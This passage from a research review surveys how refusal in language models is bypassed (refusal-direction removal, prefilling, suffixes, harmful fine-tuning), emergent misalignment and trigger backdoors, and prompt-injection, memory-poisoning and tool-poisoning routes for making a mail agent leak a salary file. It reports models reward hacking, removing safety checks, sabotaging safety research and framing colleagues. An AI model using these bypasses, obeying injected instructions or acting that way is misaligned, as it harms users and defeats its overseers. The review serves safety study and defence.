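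The claim that refusal has only one direction has held up less well. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. Removing a direction had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its answers to harmless ones, and adding it had to make the model refuse harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions, where a cone is the set of all directions that can be made by mixing a few basic ones in non-negative amounts. Cones with up to five basic directions worked in every model tested, though less reliably as the number rose, and larger Qwen models supported cones with more basic directions than smaller ones did.

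Several directions can control refusal without being separate mechanisms, because one direction can influence another as activations pass through the layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing a direction at right angles to the original one still weakened the original in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still controlled refusal to some degree. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together stopped refusals more effectively than removing the original direction alone, which suggests that they affect refusal in different ways. However, the optimisation used the same target answers for every direction, so it may have missed mechanisms that a more varied search would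 find.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) partly reconciles the two views. The researchers computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were harmful, too vague to answer, or beyond the model's abilities. The typical cosine similarity between two directions was 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, though the style of the refusal depended on which direction was added.

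Removing refusal directions revealed differences that were not apparent when they were added. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly. Removing a single direction can therefore be enough to switch off safety refusals, even if that direction is not the only thing that produces refusals. Something similar may be true of reasoning models, since *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports that safety training on activations gave Qwen3-8B a direction that raises or lowers refusal.

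### Shallow safety training

The other account from 2024 concerns how safety training changes a model's output. Suppose that before training, a model starts its answer to a harmful request with an agreeable word half the time, and then gives harmful help in 90% of those cases. The chance of a harmful answer is therefore 45%. If training cut the chance of the agreeable first word to 0.1% and changed nothing else, the chance of a harmful answer would fall to 0.09%. The model would look safe in ordinary tests, but if someone supplied the agreeable word, the chance of harmful help would still be 90%.

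Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argued that real safety training had roughly this flaw. They took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers already written. At each position in an answer, they gave the request and the answer so far to a safety-trained model and to its base version, which had no safety training, and compared the probabilities that the two models assigned to the next token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For both Llama-2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than deep inside the answer, where the safety-trained model predicted text much as its base version did.

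In a second experiment, Qi and colleagues made a model with no safety training look fairly safe by choosing the first few words of its answers. The model, the base version of Llama-2 7B, normally gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answers started with a stock refusal phrase such as "I cannot", the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

Qi and colleagues think that ordinary training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example answers have no reason to start one with harmful instructions and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards or penalises a model for answers it produces itself. A model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little training in recovering from one.

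Several interventions can stop a model refusing by changing how its answer begins. Prefilling supplies the opening words, which skips the refusal. Many adversarial suffixes come from a search for text that makes an agreeable opening likely. Sampling many answers at different randomness settings can produce such an opening by chance, with no change to the request or the weights. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the largest changes were in the first few tokens, and the model's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

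If shallowness were the cause, deeper training should help against all of these interventions. Qi and colleagues trained the model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals.

| Attack on Llama-2 7B Chat | Success before | Success after deeper training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffixes | 36.5% | 18.4% |
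| Varied sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Prefilling almost stopped working, as expected, because the new examples closely resembled it. Suffixes still worked half as often as before on this set of requests, so they may also exploit something else. The deeper-trained model remained vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, limiting how far fine-tuning could shift the first five tokens cut the success rate of the harmful examples from 88.9% to 4.6%. This limit is useful to a company that runs a fine-tuning service, but someone who has downloaded the weights can ignore it.

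Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally. Training on conversation summaries raised the harmful-answer rate of Llama-2 7B Chat from 1.5% to 23.4%, though it hardly affected Gemma. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines one reason by training Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmless requests that it tends to refuse. This also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests it had not seen. Training on the original versions of the harmless requests, which didn't provoke refusals in the same way, left its harmfulness score almost unchanged.

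*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) again found that the effect of a standard training method faded after the opening of a response. A method that trained in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 and was also more resistant to prefilling. Shallowness therefore depends on the training method, and developers can reduce it.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of harm in a model's activations become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, although they show up mainly when the researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn. The influence of this information on the output, however, fades after the first few words.

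In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested where that influence is lost. Prefilling reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then added a signal for harm back into the activations while the model was answering. Adding it over the first half of the stretch of answer studied brought refusals back to 42%, as much as adding it over the whole stretch. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength, and adding it at the first position alone restored only 9%. The critical part of the answer is therefore early but longer than a single token.

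Prefilling, which supplies the opening of a model's answer, seems to work mainly because language models continue text in the way it began. Kwon's control was a base model, which had no trained refusal to overcome. When Kwon blocked the early part of its answer from attending to the supplied opening, harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left them at 64%. The experiments are the work of one independent researcher and mostly used small models, though prefilling also cut refusals from 100% to 15% in a model with 14 billion parameters.

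### Same mechanism or same outcome?

The two accounts are compatible. Activations at the end of the prompt may determine whether the response opens with a refusal, and the opening then largely determines the rest. But this doesn't settle whether a prompt and a weight edit disable the same mechanism. That question matters, for instance, to testers who change a model's weights to estimate what untried prompts could achieve.

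The best evidence for a shared mechanism concerns adversarial suffixes and weight edits that remove the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused, each alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. Activity along the refusal direction stayed high with the random suffix but fell to about the level seen for harmless requests with the adversarial one. The eight attention heads (parts of the model that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. Both interventions therefore reduce activity along the refusal direction, the suffix by drawing these heads' attention away from the request and the weight edit by preventing any head from writing along the direction.

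Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment covered one suffix on one small model, but *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites it as showing that suffixes in general have the same mechanistic effect as removing the direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for suffixes that would suppress one of their independent directions. These suffixes succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing that direction directly. This shows that a prompt can suppress the direction, but they designed their search to find such prompts, and ordinary jailbreak prompts may not have the same effect.

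*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that jailbreak prompts reduced the strength of five refusal directions in Llama3-8B by 10% to 58%. A reduction near 10% seems unlikely to fully explain why the model stopped refusing.

Some prompts seem to stop a model refusing even though it still judges the request harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found one direction in a model's activations for whether a request is harmful and another for whether to refuse it. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes, wrongly, when they pushed its activations along the harmfulness direction, but still answered no when they pushed along the refusal direction. They also found jailbreaks that weakened the refusal signal without reversing the model's internal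 judgement of harm.

*HARC* (2026) extends this comparison to three kinds of prompt attack. A role-play attack called DAN suppressed the model's refusal signal but left its harmfulness signal intact. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, suppressed both signals. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, made the target model register the request as harmless while the refusal signal was still active. DAN resembles removing the refusal direction but PAIR doesn't, so prompt attacks as a group cannot share a single mechanism with weight edits.

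Prefilling differs from all of these because it comes after the prompt, so it cannot alter what the model has already computed about the request. Kwon found that requests the model went on to answer had registered as no less harmful than those it refused, so the failure occurs while the model is writing its response.

*Behind Harmful Compliance* (Kabir and Tiganj, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of interventions that change a model's weights. Kabir and Tiganj made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B compliant in three ways: by fine-tuning on harmful answers, by reinforcement learning that rewarded harmful answers, and by removing the refusal direction. All three brought harmfulness scores close to the maximum. Putting the original model's refusal direction back into the activations largely repaired the models whose direction had been removed, partly repaired those trained by reinforcement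 learning, and did almost nothing for those fine-tuned on harmful answers. This suggests that the three interventions did not all work simply by disabling that direction.

When asked, the models trained by reinforcement learning still rated harmful requests as policy violations, much as the original models did, while the fine-tuned models mostly lost this ability. When Kabir and Tiganj told the models to reflect on safety before answering, harmfulness on a five-point scale fell from 5.0 to 1.0 in the Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning, but only from 4.8 to 4.1 in the fine-tuned one. They treat this as a general difference between the methods, but their Llama results don't support that. Harmfulness in the Llama models fell by nearly the same amount, from 5.0 to 2.7 with reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 with fine-tuning.

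The repair results are also tentative. Fine-tuning cut the Llama model's score on school mathematics problems from 76.9% to 2.4%, and a model that badly damaged may be hard to repair regardless of how its refusals were affected. Kabir and Tiganj used one training run per method and could not fully match the amount of training across methods. Gentler fine-tuning may change the original refusal mechanism less. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal direction drifts during ordinary fine-tuning, and that holding it in place reduces the loss of safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) studies three ways fine-tuning could weaken refusal: harmful requests may activate the refusal directions less strongly, the directions themselves may change, or the activations may end up near the edge of the region that produces refusals, where a small disturbance can push them out. Restoring the old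 direction would be more likely to help in the first case than in the other two.

There is good evidence that some prompts and weight edits weaken the same refusal signal, and equally good evidence that others produce the same answer without weakening that signal. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, because researchers need to read and alter the activations. It is unknown whether the largest commercial models work the same way.

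Different ways of disabling refusal may still rely on the same weights to produce the harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that contribute to harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. These made up only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. Harmfulness then fell sharply under eight jailbreaks, including prefilling, the removal of refusal, and both together. With prefilling, the models went back to refusing, and when they could no longer refuse, they often produced incoherent text instead of usable instructions.

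These weights may be part of a shared step, since several different ways of bypassing refusal all seem to depend on them. Changing weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced answers about others, such as hate speech. However, the altered models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. The change also offered little protection against fine-tuning, since training on a few harmful examples largely restored the models' ability to give harmful answers.

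## Why do unrelated kinds of training data lead to the same broad misbehaviour?

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as faulty code, gives hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions about other subjects. Very different sets of bad examples produce this failure, and examples placed in a prompt can produce it without changing the model's weights. Researchers have therefore looked for a common cause inside the model.

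A team led by Jan Betley reported the effect in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues published a fuller journal version in 2026, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks. But it also suggested that a bored user try expired medicines from the bathroom cabinet, and it claimed that AIs should enslave humans.

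To measure this, Betley and colleagues asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and had another model score the answers for harm. They counted 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers as misaligned, against 0% for the original model. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect. The 20% figure is probably higher than a typical rate. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the original team picked the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

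Three control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class, so the flawed code alone can't be responsible. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, since an assistant that silently hands over flawed code seems to be working against the user. In the third control, a model trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly hostile, whereas the insecure-code model usually still refused openly harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is therefore a different failure from the loss of refusal.

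### Other ways to produce it

Training data without code can also cause broad misalignment. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and gave each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers from any of the fields made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones. When the researchers mixed good and bad data, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad.

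Wang and colleagues also produced the effect without showing a model any bad answers. They trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became misaligned on unrelated questions. Because a score carries much less information than thousands of written answers, they infer that the model already had some representation of this kind of behaviour, which training only had to strengthen.

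In November 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a case closer to ordinary practice. Its researchers gave a pretrained model hints on how to cheat on coding tasks and then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to pass tests without solving the problems. According to CyberScoop, the model then sabotaged safety research, cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues, though nobody had trained it to. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that forbidding the cheating made the wider misbehaviour worse. This fits the idea that implied intention matters, because cheating against orders is worse than cheating with permission.

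Wang and colleagues had earlier found a milder result. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 made-up examples of cheating on software tests, and examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning. Both models scored 0% on their main misalignment test of 44 questions. But both were more likely than honest counterparts to confidently answer questions that required tools they lacked, and to remove safety checks that blocked a goal. Whether learned cheating leads to the same failure as bad advice therefore depends on which behaviours the test covers.

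Examples in a prompt can have a similar effect while they remain there. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment with ten sets of eight harmful examples for each of two subjects, finance and extreme sports. When the prompt presented the examples as demonstrations of how to answer, 32.4% of the scored answers to other questions were misaligned with the finance examples and 33.8% with the sports examples. When it presented the same content as documents, the rates were 0.7% and 1.0%. Insecure code may not have this effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier experiments in which medical and security examples in the prompt led to misalignment rates of 2% to 17%, while insecure code led to none.

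An attacker could poison a developer's training data with bad advice or insecure code, or submit such data to a fine-tuning service. Wang and colleagues warn that wrong answers that look innocent may get past filters for malicious data. A careless developer could also include such answers by accident, though the risk from ordinary human error seems smaller. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on flawed answers written by people, they found less than 1% misalignment unless the model had also become incoherent.

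Learned cheating is a more likely accident, since a model can discover a flaw in its grader without anyone intending it. To cause it deliberately, an attacker would need some influence over the training environment. Demonstrations in a prompt require only permission to type, and they affect only that conversation. An outsider who can merely get a document in front of the model would probably achieve much less, judging by the rates near 1% in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*. (Instructions hidden in a document are another matter.)

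### A shared direction and a persona feature

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for a common cause in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. They used much the same averaging method that had isolated the refusal direction, but compared a fine-tuned model's misaligned answers with its aligned ones. According to Wang and colleagues, adding the resulting direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from many other misaligned models made them more aligned. A direction computed from one fine-tuned model could therefore reduce misbehaviour caused by different training. The directions computed from separate models were also similar, mostly with cosine similarities above 0.8.

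Wang and colleagues wanted something easier to interpret, so they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to represent each activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction, from a set of 2.1 million. They trained it on GPT-4o's activations on ordinary pretraining text. Then they compared feature activity on the test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad data, and took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They added these to the original model one at a time and narrowed the list to ten that strongly controlled misalignment.

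The strongest of the ten is most active on passages that quote morally dubious characters, and it also responds to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity separated all the misaligned models in the main comparison from the aligned ones. That activity rose noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

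Unrelated kinds of training data may have similar effects because each can make the model act more like a malicious character. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. If fine-tuning then rewards it for bad car advice, it can become more likely to give that advice by becoming more like one of these malicious characters. They also misbehave in other ways, so the model starts to do so too. Some models trained by reinforcement learning wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or similar persona.

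Haseeb and Tahir (2026, *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*) tested whether the same parts of the network were also responsible. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, then ranked each resulting model's attention heads by how far each pushed the activations towards the misalignment direction. Three heads were among the top five in all three models. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the original model.

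| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

They also copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, the copied outputs reproduced between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for a bad answer over a good one. So the outputs were partly interchangeable, even though the models were trained on different subjects. The test used only nine questions on one small model. The remaining misalignment shows that other parts of the network contribute too, especially in the medical model.

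### Limits of the shared cause

The medical, financial and sports advice datasets differ in subject but share a format, in which a user asks for advice in plain language and gets a bad answer. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested whether the shared direction extends to data in other formats. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial training had an average similarity of 0.77, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were nearly at right angles, with a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less misaligned.

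The format of the training data seems to matter separately from its content. Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content the same. Across the datasets they tested, training on the reformatted versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average. In a Qwen model, the directions from the ordinary and code versions of the medical data had a similarity of only 0.46.

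Li and colleagues propose that a model misbehaves most on questions that resemble its training data. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how far each test question was from the average training question. The closer the question, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, using the best layer for each. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some support, reporting that fine-tuning shifted activations in overlapping ways on training and test questions. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in models' behaviour. Asking for answers laid out as Python code raised the misalignment rate of every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

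These findings weaken the case for one universal direction, but they don't rule out a shared component. An average difference between good and bad answers also reflects their subject and style, so the directions for code and for medical advice could differ for reasons unrelated to misalignment. Within GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona feature more active after training on either insecure code or bad advice. But the models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or violations of privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations. A shared feature combined with features specific to the training data would fit both sets of results better than a single cause.

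*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers another explanation, that narrow fine-tuning wears away a model's existing alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, as this explanation predicts, but they caution that such models may just be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. The main problem with the explanation is that models with little or no alignment to lose also become broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and training it on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the same training made the ordinary version. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The fine-tuned base model answered everything with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task, which they warn blurs the line between insecure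 code and wider misbehaviour. Erosion may still make the problem worse in models that have had safety training.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original finding in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed significant misalignment both times, and both have more than 200 billion parameters. This suggests a size threshold, though perhaps only for insecure code. Wang and colleagues report that bad advice produced 40% misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model, and Haseeb and Tahir got high rates with 3 billion parameters.

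The largest comparison of datasets so far also found no simple relation to model size, although none of its models had more than 70 billion parameters. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training data. They scored each increase in bad behaviour from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest possible). The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. But Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8's near-zero score may be due to the fine-tuning method, which left parts of the model's unusual architecture untouched.

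Domingues and colleagues also ran the eight questions from the original experiment on all 104 fine-tuned models. The rate on those questions tracked the overall amount of misbehaviour well but was a much weaker guide to its kind. Among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code gave a rate of zero on the eight questions but increased discriminatory answers by 0.18. Some reported failures to replicate may therefore come from asking too few kinds of question, and some reported similarities between models may disappear under broader testing. Each combination had only one training run, so the exact scores could change if the training were repeated.

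Researchers also disagree about how easily emergent misalignment can be reversed. Wang and colleagues found that 35 further training steps on secure code cut the misalignment of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and that correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B with bad financial advice, and at first saw an equally fast recovery. About 40 good examples seemed to realign the model and protect it from a second round of bad data. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad data could misalign the model again. They also found that the sudden internal changes earlier work had linked to misalignment did not consistently accompany it.

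Stopping training early might prevent misalignment. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found significant misalignment, stopping before it appeared would have kept at least 90% of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues were more doubtful, because Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's coding skill was still improving while its misalignment grew.

### Misbehaviour that waits for a trigger

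Emergent misalignment can also take the form of a backdoor. Betley and colleagues trained models that behaved in broadly misaligned ways only when the user's message contained a chosen trigger, such as a particular word. An attacker doesn't have to write examples of all the harm the model will later do, because narrow examples tied to a trigger can be enough.

A model can also acquire a similar trigger without an attacker. The models that seemed unaffected until Betley and colleagues asked for Python had, in effect, an accidental trigger: the format of their training data. Attempts to remove misalignment can also leave a model with a trigger. In inoculation prompting, developers add instructions asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the request. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a test in which this cut misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini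 from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could bring much of it back. Domingues and colleagues cite 2026 experiments in which some remedies produced models that passed the standard tests but still misbehaved in particular contexts. Tests of a fine-tuned model should therefore include harmless questions written in the style of its training data, since plain questions alone may miss both planted and accidental triggers.

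## How can an agent reach the same unauthorised action by several routes?

A chat model that fails produces a bad answer, but an agent that fails can also send a file, delete a record or move money. It does this through tool calls, which are short structured outputs that name a tool and give details such as a recipient and an attachment. A program called the agent framework carries out each call and adds the result to the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output.

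To leak the salary file, the mail assistant has to find it, open it and send it to the wrong person. An attacker can cause this in several ways, which differ in what the assistant reads and which step goes wrong.

### Attacks on the mail assistant, step by step

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. Suppose an employee who has no access to salary data asks the assistant to forward the salary file to a private address and claims that the finance director has approved this. The request arrives through the same channel as legitimate requests, and nothing else in the context contradicts the claim. The assistant searches the stored files, opens the salary file and uses the mail tool to send it to the private address. It can open the file only because its own account has access to the salary folder. If it worked with the employee's permissions, the search would find nothing.

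Indirect prompt injection starts with an innocent request. A colleague asks for a summary of the morning's mail, and the assistant fetches it with the mail tool. The result includes the email with the hidden instruction, which is then in the same context as the colleague's request. If the model treats the instruction as part of its task, it finds the salary file, opens it and sends it to the address in the email.

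The benchmark *AgentCanary* includes a similar case in which the user asks for a summary of an email about holiday arrangements. The email contains a hidden instruction to take bank credentials from a file, fetch recent statements and send them to an outsider. In harder versions of such tests, the hidden instruction is written to look like a step the agent must complete before doing what the user asked.

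With memory poisoning, the assistant may have saved the false payroll address from an email without recording its source. When a colleague later asks it to send the salaries to payroll, the assistant trusts the entry like any other saved contact and uses the mail tool to send the correct file to the false address. Because the colleague did want the file sent, a check that compares the action with the user's request would find little wrong.

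The poisoned mail plugin needs only a legitimate request, such as one to send the salary file to the finance director. The plugin's description fits the task, so the assistant calls it with the correct file and recipient. The plugin's code then sends a second copy, which is not visible to the model.

Tool-description poisoning also uses an installed tool, but it works by misleading the model. An attacker who controls a tool's description, the text the model reads to learn what the tool does and when to use it, can add a false company rule, such as one requiring that a copy of every attachment go to a certain archive address. The model may then follow that rule while using a different, legitimate mail tool. The attacker's tool never has to run, so inspecting its code would not reveal the attack. This attack works more like the hidden instruction in an email than like the copying plugin.

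### One context and one set of permissions

Most of these attacks work because models receive instructions through the same channel as data, including emails, tool descriptions and memory entries. Frameworks usually mark where each piece of text came from. These marks influence the model, but they can't guarantee that it will ignore an instruction in an email, and they don't show whether a memory entry is true.

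The attacks also depend on the assistant's permissions. The assistant logs in to the file store and the mail server with its own account, so both systems receive a valid request no matter who prompted it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its authority for the wrong party. The mail assistant is a confused deputy when it opens a folder for an employee who isn't allowed to open it, and when it follows instructions in a stranger's email to send a file.

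Of these two factors, permissions matter in more cases. The copying plugin doesn't rely on anything the model reads, but it does need the assistant to hand over the file. The mix-up between the two Martins involves no hostile text either, and it leads to a leak only because the assistant can send salary files outside the company. Similarly, in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, Borah (2026) distinguishes software bugs in browser agents, which vendors can fix, from the authority an agent has while it works, which no patch changes.

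### Entries and impacts in AgentCanary

*AgentCanary*, released in June 2026 by researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group and three universities, tests the same agents with all four attack vectors and also without an attacker. None of the seven earlier benchmarks it lists for comparison covered all five conditions. *AgentCanary* classifies each test by its entry (the source of the unsafe influence) and its impact (the resulting harm).

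The five entries are the user's own request, untrusted external content, compromised skills or tools, contaminated memory or other stored state, and intrinsic failures, which arise from the agent's own decisions. The seven impacts are:

- damage to the local system, such as deleted files or a full disk
- exposure or theft of data
- contamination of memory, settings or skills
- misuse of privileges, such as switching off a safeguard
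- network attacks and remote control
- business abuse, such as fraud or spam
- unauthorised payments and other financial changes

Pairing each entry with each impact gives 35 possible kinds of test, though some are much less plausible than others.

The researchers classify entry points and impacts separately because neither determines the other, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun also found. If testers sorted attacks only by entry point, a deleted file and a leaked password that both resulted from an email would count as the same problem, although they need different checks. Many earlier lists put indirect injection, which is a cause, beside system damage, which is a result, and this makes it hard to see which combinations nobody has tested.

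Contaminated memory and poisoned skills are impacts if the attacker's aim is to get the agent to save a false rule or install a malicious skill, and entries if the rule or skill is already in place when the test begins. The payroll attack uses memory first as an impact and then as an entry.

### Results by entry

The benchmark has 496 basic tasks. Each runs in an isolated container with working tools and simulated services, including mail, calendars and bank accounts. The system records what the agent writes and what it does to files and network connections. A judge model scores how far the agent avoided harm, from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or less counts as unsafe.

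The researchers ran twelve models, eight of them open-weight, on a single agent framework, OpenClaw. Developers have since released newer models, so the pattern across entries is more useful than the ranking of individual models.

| Entry | Tasks | Average rate of unsafe outcomes | Lowest rate for any model | Highest rate for any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External content, such as emails | 181 | 9% | 0.4% | 29.3% |
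| The user's own request | 46 | 35% | 21.7% | 50.0% |
| Poisoned skills, original form | 110 | 21% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Poisoned skills, with the malicious part moved into a script | The same skills | 62% | 15.7% | 82.4% |
| Contaminated memory | 104 | 42% | 3.8% | 67.3% |
| No attacker | 55 | 41% | 20.0% | 61.8% |

A model that resists one route may be badly exposed to another. GPT-5.4 had almost no unsafe outcomes when the malicious instruction was in external content, but its unsafe rate was 38.5% with contaminated memory and 51.0% with disguised skills. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was about 4% with external content and 74.5% with disguised skills. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best overall score, did much worse on malicious requests from users (28.3%) than on contaminated memory (3.8%).

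The comparison between the two skill tests is the most informative because both use the same skills and harmful actions. The original skills describe those actions in instructions that the agent can read, while the disguised versions put them in scripts that the instructions call. Moving the actions into scripts tripled the average rate of unsafe outcomes, which suggests that agents judged skills mainly by their readable text.

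An attack's success rate also depends on how the attacker presents the instruction. Hidden instructions that stressed their own importance succeeded about 18% of the time on average, compared with 5% for each of the two other styles tested. Averaged over all three styles, the success rate rose from 9% to 18% when the attacker controlled the whole document instead of adding text to a legitimate one. In direct attacks, having an attacking model rewrite its requests in response to the agent's earlier behaviour raised the average success rate from 35% to 42%. However, it made both Claude models more cautious and reduced the success rate against them to about 20%.

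An agent can avoid harm without noticing the attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 95 out of 100 for avoiding harm from external content, but no more than 23 for recognising what was wrong. It may have kept to the user's task without recognising the hidden instruction as a threat. *AgentCanary* treats this gap as a sign of fragility. That is plausible but still a prediction, since an agent that reliably does only what the user asked doesn't need to identify every attack.

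#### Differences between frameworks

The researchers also ran the eight open-weight models on two other frameworks, Hermes and NanoClaw. On the tasks with an attacker, the average scores were nearly equal, at 51.8 out of 100 for OpenClaw, 50.4 for Hermes and 52.3 for NanoClaw. These scores combine safety, awareness and completion of the user's task.

Individual models varied much more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 59.0 on OpenClaw and 43.8 on Hermes, while GLM-5 scored 62.3 on OpenClaw and 71.7 on Hermes. The researchers read the DeepSeek transcripts and traced part of the model's drop to Hermes's stricter rules on tool permissions, which made more of its runs end early. A lower combined score can therefore reflect unfinished work as well as unsafe actions.

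#### What the averages can support

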